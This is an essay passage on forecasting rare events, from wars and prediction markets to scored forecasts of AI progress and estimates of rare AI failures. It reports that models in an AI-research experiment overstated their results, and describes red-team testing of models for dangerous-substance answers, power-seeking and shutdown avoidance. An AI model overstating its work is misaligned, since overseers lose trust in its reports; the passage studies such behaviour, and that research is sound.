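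Some evidence suggests that officials can use tournament forecasts. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a study by the US think tank CNAS, describes how a State Department bureau used them to help decide how much to invest in technology for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. The forecasts had the most influence when they differed from the bureau's own view and came with a framework for weighing the options. This is only one case, and the decision was very different from those involved in a civil war.

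Tournaments could also include questions about size, such as whether a war will kill more than 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million people. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agreed that extreme risks call for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and for logarithmic scoring, which penalizes missed disasters much more heavily. This would answer much of Taleb's objection. But questions about the highest thresholds will almost always resolve "no", so it takes a great many of them to learn how accurate the forecasts are.

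### How many questions it takes

Suppose that a forecaster says 1% on many separate questions, and a critic thinks the true rate is 3%. If *p* is the lower rate and *r* the higher one, the number of independent questions needed to tell them apart is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*r*(1 − *r*))) / (*r* − *p*)]²

The two constants are chosen so that a true rate of 1% is mistaken for 3% at most 5% of the time, and a true rate of 3% is detected 80% of the time.

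| Rates to tell apart | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 20 |
| 1% and 3% | about 240 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | about 2,400 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed when counts are this small, and an exact calculation gives about 260 for the middle row. In 240 questions, we would expect two or three events at a rate of 1% and about seven at 3%. The IARPA tournaments had a little over 400 questions in four years. If all of them had been about rare events, they would have been more than enough for one such test.

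Independent questions are also hard to find. A researcher could ask each year whether each of 150 governments will fall in the coming year and have 300 answers after two years, but in a year like 2011 several of the "yes" answers would share a cause. If questions came in groups of ten that always resolved the same way, 240 of them would provide only as much information as 24 independent questions.

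Comparing two forecasters takes even longer, because luck affects both of their scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) divides a forecaster's score into three parts. For the usual Brier score, with *p* the true probability, *q* the forecast and *x* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

(*x* − *q*)² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)² + (*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*q*)

The first two terms are the expected score, which includes a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² for a wrong probability. The last term is luck, which averages out only over many questions. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% is penalized an average of 0.0004 per question. When an event happens, that forecaster scores about 0.04 better than one who correctly says 1%, and the accurate forecaster needs 49 questions without an event to catch up.

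Luck can decide a contest among good forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better entrants' forecasts are not reliably close to the true probabilities. If many entrants' forecasts are close, the prize tends to go to someone whose small errors happened to match the outcomes. The model assumes that entrants make independent errors, which is doubtful when they all read the same news.

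### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Long-range forecasts have the same problem, and they can also take decades to resolve. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that small groups of specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last ones resolved in 2022. The questions covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would have their borders changed or lose territory to secession.

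On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others had 0.057 (on the 0 to 1 scale). The specialists also beat a formula that used the actual rate at which countries went on to acquire weapons, which no one could have known in 1988. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast.

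Long-range forecasting is possible on some subjects. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold, so the specialists' advantage in forecasting proliferation rests on a few countries, however many forecasts the researchers scored. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The probability scale went up in steps of 10%, so forecasters had to round small risks to 0% or 10%, and they rounded 65% of their answers to zero.

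The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Average forecast of nuclear use within | Specialists on nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' figures are roughly consistent with one another, since a steady risk of 5% per decade compounds to 40% over a century. For the others, 13% per decade would compound to about 75%. This suggests that the specialists had thought harder about how risk accumulates, though averages across a group need not compound exactly.

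No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better than the others, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. A single event would have reversed the verdict on who understood the risk. The specialists may well have judged the risk correctly, even though a war would have made them look wrong, or they may have misjudged it and been lucky that no war occurred.

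### Betting on wars

In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA shut down an experimental prediction market after critics called it gambling on terrorism. By 2026, anyone could bet on wars, strikes and ceasefires on Polymarket and Kalshi, or forecast them on Metaculus. A contract that pays $1 if a war begins and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

Prices are a doubtful guide to small probabilities, however. If the true chance of a war within a year is 1% and the contract sells for 4 cents, someone who bets against the war pays 96 cents and gets back 99 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody has much reason to correct the price unless the platform pays interest on the stake. These markets also pay a fixed sum however bad the war is, so Taleb's objection applies to them in full. In the working paper he listed elections as a suitable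 subject for prediction markets and revolutions as a questionable one.

The political scientist Adi Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, thinks that bettors and academics often start from the wrong base rate. Most published statistical models of war between states cover every pair of countries, including Indonesia and Bolivia. With 200 countries there are 19,900 pairs, so even two new wars a year would give a base rate of 0.01%, and almost any warning would look exaggerated. But people usually ask about a war because something has already happened, such as a troop movement or an ultimatum, so Rao takes the reference class from the International Crisis Behavior project. It records crises in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting.

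Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have involved no violence, a third minor clashes, and a quarter serious clashes, while 17% have reached full-scale war. The rate depends on how the crisis began and what was at stake.

| Type of crisis | Share that reached serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Began with violence | 61% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation | 19% |
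| Began with words, or a political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | 69% |
| Lower stakes | 37% |

This is a much better starting point than 0.01%, and forecasters can check it. By the same formula, it takes about 36 crises to tell a 17% rate from one twice as high. But it is still only a starting point. Someone who classed Russia's build-up around Ukraine in 2021 as a nonviolent military move would have started at 19%, and US agencies were right to estimate a much higher probability from the evidence they had.

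Anyone applying these rates to a current episode also has to judge whether it would count as a crisis in the data. The project does not list every provocation that fizzled out, so the average alarming event is less likely to lead to war than the average crisis in the data. If only half of the episodes that look like crises at the time would qualify, and none of the rest leads to war, the starting estimate is 8.5% instead of 17%.

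The escalation rates also don't help forecast which crises will begin. The chance of war is the chance of a crisis multiplied by the chance that it escalates. If two rivals have a 5% chance of a crisis next year, and 17% of crises escalate, their risk of war is 0.85%. If the chance of a crisis is actually 1%, the risk is 0.17%, even though the escalation rate was correct. A government with months to prepare needs to know the chance of a crisis, which is small, hard to test and dependent on shocks. The crisis data also cover disputes between states, so they would not have helped with Tunisia or Kabul.

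### Forecasts by machine

In 2011 IARPA launched a second tournament, for software that used public data, including social media, to predict events such as protests. CNAS reported that the winner, Virginia Tech's EMBERS, was almost perfect at predicting that events would occur, though it sometimes got the type of event wrong. Protests are much easier to predict where they are common, and a high score there is little evidence that a system can foresee a revolution.

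Language models can answer thousands of questions at almost no cost, which makes them far easier to test than people on ordinary events. But there are still few coups or wars to test them on. Researchers cannot simply use past ones, because the outcomes may be in a model's training data, so they have to wait for new ones. A model that matches superforecasters on events with a 10% to 90% chance provides no more evidence of skill on events with a 1% chance than they do. Until forecasters, human or machine, have been scored on a few hundred independent rare events, a good score in geopolitics is a reason to trust them mainly on questions like the ones they were scored on.

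## Forecasts of AI progress, 2022 to 2026

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and researchers usually test them within days. Unlike forecasters of great wars, people who forecast AI progress can therefore find out within a year or two how good their forecasts were. Most of the forecasts that researchers have scored since 2022 were too low. Some newer ones seem too high because the forecasters read too much into test scores.

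### Three meanings of "sudden"

People use the word for three different patterns:

- A jump in level. A new system is far better than the trend predicted, and progress then continues from there at the old pace.
- A change in slope. No single system stands out, but each year brings more progress than before.
- A smooth trend crossing a line. The pace stays the same, but systems become good enough for something that did not work before.

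Jumps and changes in slope are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose a test score has been rising by 10 points a year, and one year after some change it is 10 points above the old trend. Five years after the change, the gap will still be 10 points if the score jumped, but 50 points if the slope doubled.

AI systems can cross a threshold of usefulness abruptly even when progress is steady. An AI agent, a model that works on a computer by itself, might need to get 100 steps right in a row to finish a job. At 90% reliability per step, it would finish about one job in 38,000. At 99% it would finish 37% of them, and at 99.9% about 90%. Each improvement cuts the error rate tenfold, but most of the change from useless to useful comes from just one of them.

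Growth can also be very fast without a break. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years, which fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The industrial era looks like a break to someone who extends a straight line, but not to someone who guessed the right curve.

### How often technologies jump

The main attempt at a base rate for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept extending until 2020. Its aim was to learn whether AI is likely to jump on the way to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin. They chose measures for them, gathered past records and fitted a trend to the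 records before each candidate. Then they measured the jump in years:

size of jump = (new record − record the old trend predicted for that date) / earlier progress per year

If a record had been growing exponentially, the same calculation works with logarithms. For example, if the record had doubled every ten years and an invention made it 1,000 times better than predicted, the jump equals about ten doublings, or a century of progress.

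The group found ten events that clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. About a third of the 37 trends it studied had at least one of these large jumps, which occurred on average about once per trend every 1,000 years. Chess is the one long AI record of this kind, and the best programs' ratings never jumped by as much as ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

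The figure of one in three is too high for an ordinary technology because the project began with a list of technologies that other people had called discontinuous, according to the group's own description, quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The result also depends on the measure chosen. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but showed no clear jump in energy per dollar. Because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, halving the estimated rate of a slow, poorly recorded trend doubles the size of the jump.

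For AI, the bigger difficulty is that jumps are measured in years of past progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On this trend, a ten-year jump would be 17 doublings, from an hour of work to about 65 working years. A much smaller jump could be worrying, since even one year's progress would more than triple the length of the tasks. The base rate of jumps of a century or more in bridges and explosives is therefore weak evidence about the jumps that matter in AI.

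### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to catastrophes, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

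The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe of any kind that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

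No one can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups were badly wrong, and superforecasters were more wrong than experts. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

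| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

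The same general improvement in language models led to all four misses, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives the combined result a chance of about one in 32,000. Forecasters of the Arab uprisings who treated each ruler's fall as independent would have made the same mistake.

The errors likely arose because superforecasters did what had served them well in geopolitics, where change is usually slower than the news suggests. General caution about new technology does not explain the errors, because participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The experts did better on AI, but the test had so few independent questions that it is hard to say how much better they would do next time.

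The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. That superforecasters underestimated AI progress does not by itself show that their low estimates of AI risk are also too low. A person can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it will not kill everyone. However, someone whose low risk estimate depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

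### The continuing expert panel

Since 2025 the Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes its members as computer scientists, economists, technologists and others. The Institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the general public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see how opinions change before the outcome is known.

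LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts up to 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. An event with a 6% chance can happen, but the forecast erred in the same direction as those of 2022, by underestimating the pace of progress.

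The Institute misdescribed the panel's most widely quoted figures. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but *A major flaw (2025)* points out that the survey asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The two numbers would match if all panellists chose the same description. But a respondent who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would also answer 23%.

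Later rounds include questions that will be easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a 2026 round that included forecasts of METR's task lengths and repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The next round, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, again included a question about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

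### A break in 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on this index, on METR's task lengths, on an index of mathematics tests and on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data only and checked each curve's predictions for the following months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is an out-of-sample test, like those in conflict forecasting.

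On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

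WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before the break, so a real change could have gone undetected. The measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so models can practise on millions of problems. The same speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

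The index's latest record was a much smaller jump. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. To count as even a ten-year jump by AI Impacts' measure, a model would have had to gain 140 points at once.

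Tracking only the industry's best score can also obscure each company's own progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer argues that the slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If so, two companies adopted a similar training method about a year apart and each led the field for a while, which made it look as if the whole industry had sped up twice. This explanation is simpler than the popular one, that Anthropic's later speed-up came from AI agents helping to build AI, but the data are too sparse to rule out either.

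METR studied Anthropic's speed-up using both unpublished and public models, and concluded that a single jump could not explain it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models fits quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. Forecasters need to know how much of the speed-up came from the jump and how much from the slope, because the jump from a larger model happens once, whereas a steeper slope adds to the forecast every year.

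### Task lengths

METR's measure has changed slope more clearly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and the task length for the best public models at up to 27 hours. At that rate, task length grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

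The speed-up surprised even close observers. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra, a researcher at METR, raised a forecast a month after making it because it was already too low. The longest task that models could complete had gone from about five hours to about 12 in ten weeks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* allowed for a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 if reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, proved inefficient to scale up. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown.

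The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the present pace means that models could reach, say, a week of work about four months earlier or later. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

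The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking half an hour. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's scale treats both as a tenfold gain. Models made the easier gain mostly in 2023 and 2024, before progress sped up, so correcting for this would, if anything, make the acceleration since then look larger.

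### Pretraining loss

Before training a model to answer questions, a company trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average logarithmic score on this task. The conflict competitions used the same kind of score, and lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code for 13 of the company's models since 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months to November, models improved about as much as they would have in five years on the earlier trend. This is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and the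 gain was spread over several models, so it looks like a change in slope.

The factor of seven may be too high. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected loss would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the early line too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. The blog's writer, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that this explains the break, and a change of units alone would be unlikely to produce a leap as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

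The new slope may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. If so, the gains from two years of accumulated research and unused computing power arrived within a few months. The break would then be closer to a delayed jump, and the slope should flatten once the backlog is used up.

The loss and the index have also each failed to reflect progress at different times. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years, the loss barely changed while models improved enormously. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index. In 2026 the loss has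 fallen sharply, while the index shows no matching break in its trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long answers. A model may predict single tokens much better and still gain less than expected when it has to combine thousands of them into a solution.

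### A test that started near zero

The most striking results were on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

This rise can't be expressed in years of earlier progress, because there was none on this test. Its designers looked for puzzles that people find easy and models could not do, so scores were near zero at launch by design, and any later improvement was bound to look abrupt. The gap between 70.3% and 100% for the same model also comes entirely from the setup. The rise is best seen as models crossing a threshold where they could explore an unfamiliar environment reliably enough to finish, though nobody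 measured how smoothly the underlying ability grew.

Percentages exaggerate this kind of change in the middle of the range. In an example from *General capability and capabilities generally*, the chance of outscoring someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, which is two equal steps on the log-odds scale that many indexes use. Going from 1% to 70% is about five and a half of these steps, and going from 70% to 99% is nearly four more. Epoch's index, like IQ, has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" always means twice as fast on a particular scale.

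### From test scores to real work

Forecasters who have learned to expect rapid progress on tests can still be wrong about what that progress lets AI do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. One extrapolation for September 2026 gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate implied about 12 minutes.

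Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, whereas employees give an AI vague tasks and perhaps some that nobody could do, an objection that Naam discusses. Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, has not published comparable data. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the same kind of shortfall on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

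AI research is the most important case because a system that could do it might speed up all the trends above. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models thousands of dollars' worth of computing and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. These results come from one experiment on one method, and the models are already out of date. In October 2026, at least, models that could complete a long software task were still well short of being able to do AI research.

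### Did the old trends fail by drift?

The CIA-funded model of state failure lost accuracy because the causes of instability gradually changed. AI forecasts have a similar problem. The table shows how far a simple trend, fitted to the years before each break, would have missed the results of November 2026.

| Measure | Old trend, extended | Forecast for November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length | From one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months | About 7 hours | Up to 27 hours |
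| Epoch index | From September 2024, at half the later slope | About 159 | 174 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | From February 2026, falling 0.022 a year | A fall of about 0.02 | A fall of about 0.12 |

All three forecasts are too low. The first comparison is rough because METR has since moved to new and harder tasks, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The forecasts extended trends from earlier years, so they could not account for two later changes in how companies improve models. Companies turned to reinforcement learning on long reasoning in 2024, and OpenAI seems to have got pretraining working again in 2026.

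Drift explains the tournament's errors less well. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, well before reasoning models appeared. The 2022 participants had expected less progress than the trend at the time implied, rather than extending a trend that later broke.

AI forecasters are also much better placed to recover from drift. The Task Force had about three new onsets a year to learn from, while Epoch AI can add a data point whenever a company releases a better model, and can check within six months whether its new line works. But refitting can also mislead, because a line fitted only to 2026 would treat a one-time catch-up as a permanent pace. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly. Pachocki thinks AI could instead bring an avalanche of new pretraining advances as early as 2027. The loss would drop another 0.16 in a year at the 2026 pace but only 0.02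 at the old pace, so this disagreement should be settled much sooner than the one about great wars, which could take a century.

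## Rare failures of AI systems in use

The test scores used to track AI progress are of little use for predicting failures that happen once in a million uses. A company may test a model a few thousand times for a dangerous behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon, and then release it to people who send it billions of queries a day.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance is about 5% when *np* is 3. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule gave the limit of 1.8% a year for the Arab rulers of 2010 (3 divided by 165 years).

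After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. A company would need three billion tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways. If rewording rarely changes the outcome, the 10,000 tests give little more information than 100 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 3%.

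### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model can pass a test narrowly or easily, and the rule of three ignores the difference. Its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. The method works as follows:

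1. Collect test queries, say 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad output. Testers can repeat the query many times and count. They can also calculate the probability of one particular bad answer directly from the model, which is much cheaper.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
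4. Plot the ten scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the top scores to lie close to such a line.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries. The point for 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the riskiest query among 100,000.

The straight line means that if we write each probability as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, it shrinks by a third each time.

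| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the bad output | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 10^−1.19, or 1 in 15 | forecast |

Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no failures. But a million queries of the same kind would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one, and the riskiest 0.1% of queries would account for about 90% of the expected failures.

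Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance so they could compare the forecasts with what happened. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which implies that some forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands, though these were mostly forecasts of very small probabilities.

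The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The bell curve does badly because it mostly reflects typical queries, which provide little information about how dangerous the worst ones are.

The researchers also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a bell curve. But a model that picks the right answers to multiple-choice questions may behave differently when it has a real task and real tools.

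### What the extrapolation assumes

The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries match real ones. Suppose one real query in 10,000 comes from a kind of user the testers never thought of, and those queries fail 1% of the time. A million uses would then include 100 such queries and produce one extra failure on average, which no extrapolation from the test could reveal. Jones and colleagues did not study such mismatches, and they point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model's answers. They suggest continuing to measure after release and refitting the line as real queries come in.

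The method also assumes that the tail is regular, meaning that the pattern among the ten riskiest test queries continues among much rarer ones. Cirillo and Taleb made a similar assumption when they extended a curve from recorded wars to wars that nobody has seen. AI researchers can at least check theirs by generating 100,000 queries and examining the results. But Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead, for example from 1,000 queries to 500,000. Forecasting from 1,000 to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. They argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but in one experiment their forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the forecast.

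Testers could instead search for failures deliberately, for example by having a program adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves. This can turn up failures so contrived that no user would cause them, and it can miss kinds of failure the program wasn't looking for, so it can complement the other method but not replace it.

Later work tries to make such forecasts more efficient, or the models easier to forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) efficiently estimates the risk of each query, then calculates the chance that at least one of *n* new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. If a share *s* of queries exceeds it, that chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With *s* at 1 in 10,000, it is 63% for 10,000 queries and over 99% for 50,000. The experiment used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, and set aside 30% of them for testing and 70% to stand in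 for real use. The forecasts therefore covered just over twice as many queries as the test, which is much easier than forecasting for a hundred times as many.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It fits the same kind of line to the highest risk scores, then trains the model to bring its rarer failures closer to the line. A model could also fit the line by becoming more dangerous, so the training allows each correction only if it lowers the risk on that task. However, the model may become predictable only on tasks like those in its training.

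### When failures are not independent

All these calculations assume that each use fails independently of the others, but AI agents can fail together for a shared reason, as Afghanistan's provinces did. If a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one will fail per day, whether the failures are independent or share a cause.

| | Independent failures | One cause that makes all fail |
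|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A company that tested its 1,000 agents one at a time would measure a daily failure rate of 0.1% whether the agents fail independently or all together from a shared cause. Running all 1,000 together for a day would not help much, because if the cause is shared, 99.9% of days would pass without a failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that joint failures happen on less than one day in 1,000 would take 3,000 separate days without one, or three million agent-days of testing.

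Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If only 1% of that risk comes from a cause common to all of them, all 1,000 will fail together on average one day in 100,000. That is about 100 times as likely as ten or more agents failing independently on the same day. Copies of one model are especially likely to fail from a common cause because they have the same training and often the same instructions and computer systems.

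### The attack on Hugging Face

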